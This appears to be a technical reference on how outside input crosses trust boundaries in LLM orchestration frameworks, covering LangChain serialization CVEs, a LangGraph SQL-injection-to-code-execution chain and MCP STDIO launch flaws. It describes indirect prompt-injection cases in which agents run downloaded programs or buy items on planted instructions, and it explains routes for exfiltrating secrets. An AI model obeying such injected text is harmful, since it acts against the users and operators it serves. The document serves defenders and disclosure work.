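# Trust boundary failures in LLM orchestration frameworks: how outside input reaches tool registration and model calls

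## What orchestration frameworks do with outside input

An orchestration framework is a software library that passes messages, tools, stored state and settings between an application and one or more language models. Examples include LangChain, LangGraph, Semantic Kernel and Langflow. The framework formats requests for a particular model provider, reads the replies, runs the functions the model asks for and saves the conversation, so developers don't have to write that code themselves. It does this with the application's own permissions, which gives it access to the application's API keys, files and network connection.

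Much of the data that passes through an orchestration framework is outside input, meaning data that someone other than the application's developer or operator can influence, such as a web page, another company's API response or a prompt that a stranger published. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party with less authority to code that acts with more, so the code has to check the data first. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, define the term similarly and split the check into three parts: identity (who is asking), authorization (what that party may do) and trust propagation (whether the origin of a request or a piece of data is still recognizable after it has passed through several components). Trust propagation is probably the hardest of the three for a framework, because a framework's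 purpose is to merge data from many places into one list of messages.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a travel assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. To answer, the assistant retrieves hotel reviews, loads a shared prompt from a public hub, connects to a remote tool server, calls a model and saves its state.

A retriever turns the question into a vector of numbers, finds the stored reviews with the nearest vectors and adds their text to the model's input. Anyone who can post a review can therefore add text to that input, even if they have never used the assistant. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, treats attackers who do this as a separate class of adversary, the malicious content provider. The code that receives the reviews only joins strings and has hardly any authority, but the model that reads those strings can also request actions. Indirect prompt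 injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. A line in the project's README file tells the AI to download and run a program, and the assistant does so with its shell tool.

Next the assistant loads the shared prompt. On the LangSmith Hub, where LangChain users publish prompts, a prompt is a manifest, a serialized description of a prompt or agent that can include model settings as well as text. The framework deserializes the manifest inside the running application, rebuilding program objects from data controlled by the prompt's publisher or anyone who has since got into the publisher's account. *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of security advisories, lists what a manifest can set: the web address that model calls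 go to, their headers, the model name and other constructor arguments. A manifest can also refer to secrets, which the loader fills in from the application's environment variables if the developer has turned that option on. GitLab advises treating these prompts as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

The tool server is another source of outside input. A tool is a function that the framework describes to the model and runs when the model calls it. Tool registration adds a function, with its name, description and parameter schema (a formal list of the arguments it takes), to the set the model may call. For tools on other servers, the assistant uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets applications discover and call them. The server sends its list of tools and the framework registers them. The server's operator, or an intruder on that server, therefore writes text that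 the model will read and determines which functions the model can choose from. LangChain's reference page for *bind_tools*, the method that attaches tools to a model, lists four accepted forms: dictionaries, types, functions and ready-made tool objects. Data from a remote server usually arrives as a plain dictionary too, and the form doesn't show whether the developer or an outside party wrote the definition.

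The settings that point to an MCP server matter as much as the server itself. When the server runs on the same machine as the assistant, the settings contain the command that starts it, so anyone who can edit the settings can start a program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore groups tool servers and imported settings together as files that "can name programs or allow tools".

When the assistant calls the model, the framework translates its messages, tools and settings into the model provider's request format, then translates the response back into framework objects. This step, called provider conversion, is needed because providers use different formats. LangChain's *How to use chat models to call tools* describes OpenAI's format, which wraps each tool in an object of type "function" with a name, a description and a JSON schema for the parameters. According to LangChain's *Tool/function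 calling*, the bindTools method handles the conversion and passes the tools along each time the application invokes the model. Together, the converter and the provider client choose the address, attach the API key and give each message a role, which marks its text as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The data they handle at this point mixes the user's question, strangers' reviews, a prompt publisher's settings and a server's tool descriptions.

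The model's reply is also outside input. It contains the name of the chosen tool and its arguments, and prebuilt LangGraph components such as ToolNode will often run the tool on the user's behalf, as LangChain's *Tool calling* explains. A developer who uses such a component without adding a check lets the model's output run a function directly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes the reply as "a request, not a decision". Dehghantanha calls the model an untrusted code generator, and Microsoft, which develops Semantic Kernel, warns developers that a model is not a security boundary.

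Suppose one of the assistant's tools fetches hotels' web pages. If a review steers the model towards an address inside the company's network, the server will fetch that address instead. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a network request to an address of their choice, often one they could not reach from outside.

Last, the assistant saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which a run can resume. The checkpoint may contain input from everyone mentioned so far, and anyone with write access to the database can add to it. When the user returns, the framework reads the checkpoint, rebuilds the objects and continues with its old permissions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists persistent memory as one of seven trust boundaries and calls it temporal because text from one session can appear in a later one. LangGraph uses thread IDs to keep runs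 separate, but Lazer and colleagues caution that such identifiers do not necessarily establish who is making the request.

### Five kinds of failure

In each of the failures below, outside input decides something that the developer should have decided. The grouping is this reference's own.

| What outside input decides | How it could happen in the travel assistant | Does the model have to cooperate? |
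|---|---|---|
| An object's type | A shared prompt or a checkpoint names the class that the loader builds | No |
| A tool's existence or definition | The remote server rewrites a description after the developer has approved it, or the framework offers the model an internal helper function by mistake | Not for the registration, but usually for the harm that follows |
| Code or a file path | The city name in a hotel search ends up inside an expression that the program evaluates, or a file name points outside the permitted folder | Usually, because the model fills in the argument |
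| The destination or credentials of a request | A shared prompt sends model calls, with the API key, to a stranger's server, or a tool fetches an internal address | No if a setting holds the address, yes if the model supplies it |
| A message's role | Text from a review reaches the provider with the label of a system message | Not for the relabelling, but the model has to act on it |

Other papers use different classifications. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* sorts input by source into six kinds, the last of which is anything that starts a turn when no one is present. Lazer and colleagues classify by pairs of components, such as user-to-model and agent-to-agent. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) pairs a class of untrusted data with a class of privileged operation and attaches a yes/no question to each pair, such as whether an operand is safe to pass to the executor.

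Security analysts call the place where outside input enters a program a source, and the sensitive operation it may reach a sink. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler plots sources against sinks in a matrix and writes the possible harm in each cell. Sorting by what the input decides is close to sorting by sink. This is useful in practice because the fix also tends to be at the sink, such as a loader that builds only listed types or a request function that refuses unlisted hosts.

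One incident can fall under two headings. Microsoft found that the .NET version of Semantic Kernel had accidentally offered the model a file-download helper as a tool. The model also chose where on the host machine to save the file, and the framework did not check the path. The developers first withdrew the helper from the model, then added path validation for programmers who call it themselves.

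Some harm falls outside all five. In Brauchler's example, a user asks about the weather, the weather service's response includes an instruction to buy a book a hundred times, and the assistant has a purchase tool. The tool is genuine and its arguments are well formed. The design error was letting the model use a purchase tool after it had read the weather service's text. Brauchler's rule is that developers can trust a model exactly as much as its least trusted input. Formal labels that record the origin of data are one way to enforce a similar rule.

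### Failures that never involve the model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability. An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is one that a language model's action triggers. The model may generate code or a query that the program then runs, choose a tool or the tool's arguments, or produce output that later code parses or displays unsafely. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability occurs in the same sort of software but does not need any such action by the model to trigger it.

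To compare how common the two kinds are, the researchers collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities from a bug bounty platform, matched to 230 open-source components, and five researchers traced the attacker's route by hand. Only 116 were related to language models under either definition. Of these, 41 needed the model and 75 did not. Generated code or expressions accounted for 20 of the 41, and generated database queries and tool actions for 7 each. The share that needed the model was similar in an earlier dataset, at 11 of 1,229 cases (0.9%, against 1.4% here). The researchers excluded doubtful cases from the 41, so the true share may be a little higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that most recorded flaws in this software are ordinary ones. The researchers' examples include an SSRF flaw in LiteLLM, a library that gives many model providers a common interface,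 and a deserialization flaw in InvokeAI, an image-generation program.

A malicious shared prompt can do its damage while the loader is building objects, before the model receives any input, so neither refusal training nor a safety instruction in the prompt can prevent it. The attack through the city name, by contrast, requires getting the model to pass on a strange string, which may fail on one attempt and work on the next.

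Dehghantanha has a measure that makes the point more exactly. Draw the system as a graph *G* whose nodes are stages and whose edges are permitted influences. Let *U* be the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions. The privilege-escalation distance is then

PED = min dist_G(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π,

or in words, the number of steps on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. A review has to pass through the model and the tool runner before it can cause a command to run. A manifest that chooses an object's type may need only the loader. Since the measure takes the minimum over all paths, extra barriers around the model leave the distance unchanged as long as the shorter path through the loader stays open.

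The model-dependent flaws are still important. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of them (21 of 41) are rated critical, a larger share than in any of their comparison groups. The exact percentage deserves little weight because the sample is small and comes from projects on one bounty platform.

### Records, scores and advisories

Much of the evidence about these failures comes in three forms that look alike to a newcomer, one of which is the CVE record. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities common identifiers, and a CVE record is the descriptive data for one identifier (CVE Program, 2020). A numbering authority, often the software's supplier, provides the data, and other authorized publishers may add to it.

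Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an authority should assign an identifier if it has "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, the flaw is or will be public, and the product falls within its scope. It doesn't need evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. Flaws that maintainers can fix independently should get separate identifiers, so one bad design may produce several records. Products that were never publicly available should get none, so a vulnerability in a company's in-house assistant normally goes unrecorded. Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented changes that an authorized user makes to the defaults should not, so a dangerous framework feature that developers must turn on themselves may never appear in the database.

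The CVE Program's record of the shared-prompt flaw in LangSmith, *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), contains a short description, the affected versions (before 0.8.0 of the Python library and 0.6.0 of the JavaScript one), a severity score of 7.1 and a weakness class. The class is number 502, deserialization of untrusted data, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. GitHub published the record as numbering authority on 27 May 2026.

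That score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical. The abbreviations beside the score show how it was reached. Here, an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, with low complexity and no prior privileges, but a user must take some action. The impact is high on confidentiality, low on integrity and nil on availability. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". When a supplier withholds details, the database's staff assume the worst case, and a flaw with no published details gets a 10.0.

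A security advisory, which tells users which versions have a flaw and what to do about it, is often more useful than the CVE record. According to GitLab's entry for the same LangSmith flaw, an application is exposed only if it pulls a public prompt by owner and name, an untrusted or compromised account published or changed that prompt, and the application uses it without independent validation. GitLab adds that prompts from within one's own organization also carry a risk if someone steals a key or takes over a colleague's account. The CVE record mentions neither these conditions nor the internal risk, so a team that never pulls public prompts could easily misread the 7.1 score as describing its own situation.

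### How far each kind of evidence reaches

An advisory shows that a path existed in certain versions of a program, but not how many applications were exposed or whether an attacker ever used it. The CVE record for the LangSmith flaw includes a note dated 2 June 2026 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". This means only that CISA knew of no exploitation on that date.

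Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, reviewed 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and found that the advisories also have no field recording whether a language model plays a part in the flaw. They had to label a random sample of 100 by hand, and assigned prompt injection to 18 of them. In the full set, the most frequent weakness classes were code injection (24 occurrences), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), all of them old classes. They found no new class specific to language models. Their set contains only disclosed flaws selected by keyword, so it cannot show how common such flaws are in all software of this kind.

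Program analysis, which traces data through code from source to sink, can find paths that nobody has reported. A path in the code may still be unreachable in a real application, or pass through a check that the tool did not recognize. Controlled experiments can measure how often an attack works, but only for the models and settings tested. Lazer and colleagues ran all twelve of their experiments on one small model, gpt-4o-mini. This keeps the comparison between frameworks fair, but it makes the rates a poor guide to newer models. They counted an attack as a success only if the unauthorized effect occurred and recorded attempts separately, a distinction that many experiments blur.

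Researchers who observe deployed systems can see what is reachable on the internet or what attackers have tried against a monitored server, but usually much less of what happened inside those systems. A mathematical proof holds for systems that meet its assumptions. A patch shows that maintainers closed a path, but not which users have installed it.

Dehghantanha grades sources from A, for peer-reviewed work with artifacts or formal proofs, down to D, for industry reports and grey literature. A maintainer's advisory would presumably rank last on that scale, although it is about the best source available on whether version 0.5 of a library had a particular vulnerability. There is also little peer-reviewed work to compare it with. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and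 kept 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 66% covered attacks on what the model reads, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, while four papers (4.7%) covered tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape.

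## Case reports of stored data that turns into live objects

In late 2025 the security researcher Yarden Porat reported serious flaws in how LangChain and LangGraph save objects and rebuild them. LangChain could treat an ordinary dictionary as one of its own saved objects. LangGraph could load a checkpoint forged by a user who was only supposed to search existing ones.

### What the "lc" key means

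LangChain saves an object as a dictionary with a few fixed keys. The key "lc" marks the dictionary as a saved LangChain object, and "type" gives its type. If the type is "constructor", "id" contains the path to a class and "kwargs" contains the arguments for creating an instance. If the type is "secret", "id" names a secret for the loader to look up. The function dumps() writes this format as JSON text, and dumpd() produces it as a dictionary. The functions load() and loads() reverse the process by replacing each marked dictionary with an object.

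Messages and documents can also hold free-form data such as metadata, which may include a dictionary with a key called "lc". Before the fix, dumps() and dumpd() copied such a dictionary into their output unchanged, so the loader could not tell plain data from a saved object. This flaw is CVE-2025-68664. Cyata (2025), the security company that published Porat's finding, says the flaw was two and a half years old. Porat overlooked it at first because the faulty step was in the saving code, while an auditor worried about deserialization naturally reads the loading code.

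The usual remedy for a reserved word is escaping, which means marking ordinary data that happens to contain the word so that a reader won't take it for a command. Suppose a hotel review in the travel assistant's document store has this harmless dictionary in its metadata, under the key "note":

```
{"lc": 1,
 "type": "constructor",
 "id": ["langchain_core", "messages", "ai", "AIMessage"],
 "kwargs": {"content": "Quiet rooms"}}
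```

AIMessage is the class that LangChain uses for a model's replies. The review goes through one save and one load as follows.

| Step | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| dumpd() saves the review | It copies the note unchanged | It puts the note inside a wrapper, a dictionary whose only key is "\_\_lc_escaped\_\_" |
| load() reads the saved review | It finds "lc" and builds the class that the note names | It finds the wrapper, removes it and leaves the contents alone |
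| The application looks up the note | It gets a live AIMessage object with the text "Quiet rooms" | It gets the original dictionary |

This example does no damage because an AIMessage only holds text. But in the unpatched version, the reviewer has chosen a class and its arguments, and the application gets an object where its code expects a dictionary.

LangChain's developers test the fix in much the same way. One of their unit tests, which the code-documentation site Supermodel reproduces, puts a marked dictionary with a placeholder class name into a message's metadata. It then checks that the saved form contains the wrapper and that the loaded message contains the original dictionary.

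Because a user's data might already look like a wrapper, the framework escapes any dictionary whose only key is the wrapper's, as well as any dictionary with an "lc" key, according to the source code that Supermodel copies. A dictionary that already looked like a wrapper ends up with two wrappers, the loader removes one, and the data comes back unchanged. LangChain's reference documentation calls this an allowlist approach, because only dictionaries that the framework's own conversion method produced count as objects.

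### How model output reaches the loader

A LangChain message keeps its text in one field and extra data from the model provider in others, chiefly *additional_kwargs* and *response_metadata*. The maintainers name these two fields as the most common entry point for attacks, and their advisory, reproduced in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities as *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), describes the general route. In the travel assistant, a review containing an indirect prompt injection would steer the model into producing a marked dictionary in its reply. Provider conversion would place that dictionary in one of the two fields. The application would then stream its progress to a log or web page using the older streaming functions, which serialize each message and load it again. During loading, the framework would build whatever the dictionary describes, although the developer never called load().

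The maintainers list twelve affected uses:

- two streaming functions, astream_log() and version 1 of astream_events() (version 2 is safe)
- the wrapper that adds message history to a chain
- caches of model output
- three ways of storing or retrieving documents
- two tools that read recorded runs
- prompts pulled from the public hub (a separate flaw from CVE-2026-45134)
- direct calls to load() or loads(), either on untrusted data or on the output of dumps() and dumpd()

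"Most common" is the maintainers' judgement, and neither they nor Cyata support it with a count of attacks. The route through the model also works only if the model reproduces a precise structure and the provider's format carries that structure into the right field. Several of the other routes don't depend on the model's output. For example, the application only has to read a poisoned document from a store or a poisoned cache entry.

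Cyata cites LangChain download figures from December 2025, about 847 million in total and 98 million in the preceding month. Those figures include automated builds and repeat installations, and are weak evidence of how many applications used one of the twelve features on data an outsider could influence.

### What an attacker could build and read

The "secret" kind lets an application save a model client without writing its API key into the file. LangChain saves the name of the key, and the loader fills in the value. The loader looked first in a list of secrets the developer had supplied. If the name wasn't there, it looked in the application's environment variables, because the setting *secrets_from_env* was on by default. An attacker who could get a marked dictionary into the saved data could therefore name an environment variable and have the loader replace the dictionary with that variable's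 value. If the application later showed the loaded data to the attacker, for instance in a conversation, the attacker could read the secret.

Cyata also found a way for attackers to steal secrets without seeing the assistant's replies. One class that the loader allowed, a client for Amazon's Bedrock model service, sends a network request as soon as a program constructs it. The saved data could set the address of that request and, through a secret reference, put the value of an environment variable into one of its headers, so building the object was enough to send the secret to that address.

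The loader had an allowlist at the time, and this attack worked within it. A list of approved packages keeps out arbitrary Python classes, but it is only as safe as the constructors of the classes it admits. According to Cyata, most of those constructors do nothing of interest, and finding one that did took some searching. The two accounts disagree about which packages were on the list. The maintainers name three (langchain_core, langchain and langchain_community), while Cyata also includes the packages for OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. This matters because the Bedrock client is in the Amazon package. Cyata's version is safer to plan for because Cyata describes the exact class and the request it makes.

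It is less clear whether the flaw also lets an attacker run code. Another approved class, PromptTemplate, accepts templates in Jinja2, a template language that can execute Python when a program fills in the template. Cyata could build such a template through the loader but found no way to make the loader itself fill it in, so the application would have to do that later. Cyata suspected that a direct route existed and asked other researchers for ideas. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that the flaw lets remote attackers achieve arbitrary code execution. The official severity score of 9.3 better fits Cyata's more cautious account. It is based on a high impact on confidentiality, a low one on integrity and none on availability, whereas someone who can run any code can also alter and delete data. For most operators, the stolen API keys would be reason enough to upgrade, even without code execution.

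### The patch and its successor

Porat reported the flaw through the bounty platform huntr on 4 December 2025. The maintainers replied the next day and published within three weeks. They paid $4,000; the project's previous highest bounty was $125. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists two fixed versions of the Python package langchain-core, 0.3.81 for the older series and 1.2.5 for the newer one. The OSV entry lists only 0.3.81, so a scanner relying on it alone would miss the vulnerable version 1.2.4.

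Besides adding the wrapper, the maintainers changed three defaults in load() and loads(), and warned that the changes would break some existing programs:

- A new setting, *allowed_objects*, limits which classes the loader may build. Its default is "core".
- The loader no longer reads secrets from the environment unless the developer turns that on.
- A new check blocks Jinja2 templates unless the developer switches it off.

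The maintainers' advisory is unclear about which classes "core" covers. One passage limits it to classes inside langchain_core, but according to the migration notes, saved OpenAI and Anthropic clients will load without changes. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by listing the exact classes they expect, as the maintainers recommend.

The JavaScript version of LangChain had the same flaw, tracked as CVE-2025-68665. Its toJSON() method, which runs whenever a program converts a LangChain object to JSON text, failed to escape marked dictionaries. According to the maintainers' advisory, republished in GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025), the fix is the same wrapper. The old loader read secrets from the environment unless told not to, although no default was stated. This is now off by default, and a missing secret raises an error instead of silently becoming an empty value. The patch also limits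 nesting to 50 levels to keep deeply nested data from crashing the loader. It adds no *allowed_objects* setting, because the JavaScript loader can build only classes from import maps, which are lists of modules that the developer passes in. That protection holds as long as no developer fills an import map from user input. The fixed versions are 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of @langchain/core, and 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 of the langchain package.

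The escaping wrapper protects only data that has passed through the repaired saving function. If an attacker writes the JSON directly and the application passes it to load(), there is no wrapper, and the loader interprets the markers as before. The same is true of anything the application saved before it was upgraded, because installing a new version doesn't rewrite old files. In both cases, only the new defaults protect against the old behaviour.

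Parts of LangChain didn't use the new defaults. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), published in May, describes older code that called load() with *allowed_objects* set to "all", the widest approved list. The affected features, all from the December advisory, were message history, astream_log() and version 1 of astream_events(). An application was exposed if it accepted structured input such as JSON from outside, didn't reduce it to a fixed form, kept the nested dictionaries in its run data and used one of those features. A service that converted each request to a plain string before calling LangChain was unlikely to be exposed.

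The same release also corrected a flaw in the escaping, where a faulty check for secret markers let some constructor dictionaries pass through dumps() without a wrapper. The fixes for both problems are in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, so an operator who last upgraded in December does not have them. The severity score is 8.2. In the fuller text of the advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564*, the example is again an AIMessage containing text the attacker chose.

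### A checkpoint that nobody saved

LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each step of a run, using a component called a checkpointer. The SQLite checkpointer stores each checkpoint as a row in a database table. The row contains the thread ID, the state as bytes, a label for the format of those bytes, and metadata such as the user's name and the step number.

An application that lets users browse their earlier runs can call get_state_history(). This function accepts a filter, a dictionary of metadata keys and the values to look for, and passes it to the checkpointer, which builds an SQL query. The checkpointer sent the values separately from the query text, so the database could never treat them as part of a command, but it inserted the keys directly into the text. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) records this as CVE-2025-67644, an SQL injection flaw. A search page with a "filter by" box can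 easily send keys as well as values from users, which the developers perhaps did not expect.

By itself this flaw let a user read checkpoints that the filter should have hidden. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined it with a second flaw to run commands on the server:

1. The attacker's filter key extends the query so that the results include one extra row, whose contents the attacker has made up. The row exists only in the results. The table itself doesn't change.
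2. LangGraph takes the row for a saved checkpoint and passes its bytes to the deserializer for the format named in the row. The attacker chose that label too, and chose MessagePack.
3. The MessagePack deserializer calls a function that the bytes name.

MessagePack is a binary format, more compact than JSON, that lets developers add their own extension types. LangGraph used these extension types to save Python objects. One of them stored the name of a module, the name of something inside that module, and an argument. To rebuild the object, LangGraph imported the module, looked up the name and called it with the argument. This works well for a date or a set, but the code didn't check the names, so stored data could name a function in Python's standard library that runs operating-system commands. This second flaw is CVE-2026-28277.

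The other formats were less useful to an attacker. LangGraph could also read pickle, Python's own object format, which is well known to be unsafe, but only if a developer had enabled it. LangGraph's JSON loader had the "lc" problem described above, which Porat says does not lead to code execution.

A third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affects the Redis checkpointer, and accounts of it differ. Porat describes it as the same kind of injection with the same preconditions. Check Point, where Porat published the research, says in its summary that the chain can be exploited with either the SQLite or the Redis checkpointer. The maintainers, in their advisory (GCVE's *GHSA-5MX2-W598-339M*, 2026), describe a narrower flaw that lets a user read other users' threads. It affects a package in the JavaScript version of LangGraph, whereas the MessagePack flaw is in the Python version. Porat links only the SQLite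 and MessagePack flaws into a chain. On that evidence, the Redis flaw exposes private conversations but doesn't lead to code execution.

The Redis flaw is easier to reach in one respect, because that checkpointer inserted both keys and values without escaping. An application that fixed the filter keys but let users type the values was exposed with Redis but not with SQLite.

### Who was exposed, and what the fixes require

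The full chain needed a self-hosted Python application with the SQLite checkpointer, a page or endpoint that calls get_state_history(), and user-supplied filter keys. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month by Porat's count, but nobody has published an estimate of how many installations met all of those conditions. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the SQLite flaw by 11 December 2025 (MITRE, *CVE-2025-67644*) or of the MessagePack flaw by 6 March 2026 (MITRE, *CVE-2026-28277*). Porat published the full chain in June, after both dates, so these records can't show whether anyone used it afterwards.

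The SQL injection did not affect LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's managed platform, because it runs on PostgreSQL and customers can't install their own checkpointer, so the faulty SQLite code never runs there. The assurance about the MessagePack flaw is weaker. In GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), the maintainers say they are not aware of a risk to hosted deployments, because typical configurations keep attackers away from the stored checkpoints. That protection depends on access control and would fail if someone found another way to supply the bytes. Porat also found a weakness in both the PostgreSQL and SQLite checkpointers, which inserted numbers such as a result limit directly into queries. Python doesn't enforce declared types at runtime, so text could have arrived in place of a number. The maintainers changed this code too, but in the SQLite advisory they declined to call the limit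 parameter a vulnerability, since an application would first have to pass on unchecked input of the wrong type.

Porat disclosed all three flaws on 19 November 2025. The SQLite fix came three weeks later in langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 and is enough to break the chain. The Redis fix followed in February 2026, in version 1.0.2 of the Redis package, and the MessagePack fix in March. The maintainers' advisory lists the MessagePack fix under langgraph 1.0.10, while Porat's timeline lists it under langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1, a separate package, so operators should check both.

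Upgrading alone does not close the MessagePack flaw, because the new version restricts what the deserializer rebuilds only in strict mode, which is off by default. Otherwise, LangGraph still rebuilds every type and logs a warning about unregistered ones. An operator has to set the environment variable LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK or pass an explicit list of permitted types. In strict mode the deserializer accepts a short built-in list (dates, decimal numbers, sets, file paths and the like). When the application compiles its graph, LangGraph adds the types mentioned in the graph's definitions and a set of common message classes, so few developers should have to write the list by hand. Some checkpointers don't support the list derived from the graph, and then LangGraph may skip the check with a warning. A developer who supplies a custom unpacking function also bypasses the check.

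The maintainers made the opposite choice for LangChain in December, when they adopted safe defaults even though the change broke existing programs. Compatibility is a fair reason for caution with checkpoints, because refusing a type could make a user's saved run impossible to resume. But an application can run the patched version of LangGraph and keep the old behaviour, and a scanner that compares version numbers won't detect this.

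### Does it help that the application wrote the data?

Developers often defend a permissive loader by saying that it only reads what the application itself has written. The LangGraph maintainers argue similarly in the MessagePack advisory that an attacker must be able to write to the checkpoint store, which in most deployments would already be a serious incident. They call the flaw a post-exploitation issue, rate it moderate and report no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments.

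This argument holds for many installations. Someone who controls the database can already read conversations and change what the assistant remembers, and the flaw adds the ability to run code. But the argument assumes that every row a query returns was stored in the table, and Porat's extra row never was. The attacker needed only search permission, not write access. By March the SQLite patch had closed that route for everyone who had installed it, which may be what the maintainers meant by "existing deployments". However, the two fixes are in different packages, so an operator could easily have installed only one.

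Severity scores don't reflect this sort of combination because each one covers a single flaw. The SQLite flaw was scored 7.3 on the assumption of a local attacker, and the MessagePack flaw was scored on the assumption of an attacker with high privileges. The maintainers also suggested that the SQL injection might give users nothing new, since people who can choose filter keys probably have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. That reasoning holds if the worst outcome is reading more rows, but not if a row can start a program, because permission to search a history doesn't normally include permission to run commands on the server.

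In the LangChain case, the application did write the data itself, but the defence still fails. The framework's code produced all the saved text, but a reviewer or a model had chosen part of the content, and the saving function did not distinguish that part from the framework's own data. In their advisory, the maintainers warn developers against "trusting your own serialization output".

If the application cryptographically signed each item when saving it and checked the signature before loading, the extra row in LangGraph would fail the check, because the attacker doesn't have the signing key. The marked dictionary in LangChain would still pass, because the application itself would have written and signed it. The loader would then treat the marker in the user's data as genuine. Only escaping the user's data, or using a format that stores it separately from type markers, prevents this.

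A class allowlist works in both cases, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the data. But some risk remains, because an application that saves conversations has to let the loader rebuild messages, so AIMessage will be on almost any list. If a marked dictionary reaches the loader without its wrapper, an attacker can still create a message that appears to come from the assistant. If the application then adds that message to the conversation, the model will process the attacker's text as its own earlier output.

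## Case reports of outside input that creates or exposes a tool

The LangChain and LangGraph flaws let stored data determine which objects a framework builds. Outside input can also give a model tools that the developer never chose. Tool registration can involve three separate actions: starting a tool server, importing its names, descriptions and parameter schemas, and exposing one of the application's own functions to the model. Most of the cases below concern starting a server, which can also do damage soonest because it runs a program before the model receives any tool descriptions.

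### How a settings entry starts a program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has several transports, which carry messages between an application and a tool server. A server on the same machine usually uses STDIO (standard input and output), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Under the MCP specification for STDIO, the application's MCP client launches the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output.

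The client therefore needs to know which program to launch. In the travel assistant, the settings for a hotel-search server might look like this:

```
{"hotel_search": {
   "transport": "stdio",
   "command": "python",
   "args": ["hotel_server.py"]}}
```

Cantina, a security company, traced such an entry through the source code of LangChain's MCP adapter and of the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that implement the protocol:

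1. The developer passes the settings to the adapter's client class, MultiServerMCPClient.
2. The adapter checks that "command" and "args" are present and opens a STDIO session with them. It doesn't check which program they name.
3. The SDK copies the values into a structure called StdioServerParameters and starts the process.
4. The client and the new process begin to exchange MCP messages, and the client can ask for a list of tools.

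Langflow, a visual builder for language-model workflows, works in almost the same way. It reads the values from its settings page, and one of its utility modules passes them to StdioServerParameters.

The client has to run a program to check whether it is an MCP server. If the command names some other program, the exchange of messages fails and the client reports an error, but by then that program has already run.

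The TypeScript SDK starts the process without a shell, so an attacker can't inject a second command by putting a semicolon in an argument. An attacker who controls the "command" field can still choose which program runs. The settings can also include environment variables and a working directory, and both can change what a harmless-looking program does.

### Four routes to the launch command

In April 2026, OX Security published a series of cases in which outside input reached these settings. The technical part, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describes the attacks on Langflow, Letta, Flowise and Windsurf. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists the affected versions and about a dozen other products.

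Langflow has the simplest route. Its settings page lets a user add a STDIO server and type in the command. The page requires a session token, but Langflow issues one to any visitor through an automatic login. Anyone who can reach the installation over the network can therefore run programs on it with Langflow's permissions. Langflow's developers expected people to use it on their own laptops, where automatic login is a reasonable convenience, but OX found hundreds of installations on the public internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and says the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March. The advisory lists every version as affected and gives no CVE identifier.

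Keeping such a program off the internet helps but isn't always enough. GPT Researcher, a research assistant that people run on their own computers, had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-65720), and OX could trigger it from a web page opened in the user's browser. A login requirement can be just as weak. Bisheng, another platform on OX's list, requires an account, but anyone can register.

Letta is a platform for building agents with long-term memory. Its web interface offered only two transports, both for remote servers, but OX's researchers found in the source code that Letta's own servers also accepted STDIO. They logged in, asked the site to test a connection, and edited that request to use STDIO and include a command, which then ran on Letta's production servers. OX calls this a simulated man-in-the-middle attack, a term that normally means intercepting someone else's traffic. The researchers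 altered only their own request, which any user can do with ordinary tools. DocsGPT, a document assistant, had the same flaw (CVE-2026-26015). Both companies have fixed their official websites, but OX still lists all self-hosted versions of Letta and version 0.15.0 of DocsGPT as vulnerable.

Flowise, a visual builder like Langflow, had a defence that allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. One of the allowed programs was a package runner, which fetches and runs other people's code. OX put its command in the package runner's arguments, and the filter did not block it. Upsonic, an agent framework, had a similar list of allowed programs with the same weakness. Its maintainers responded by adding a warning in version 0.72.0.

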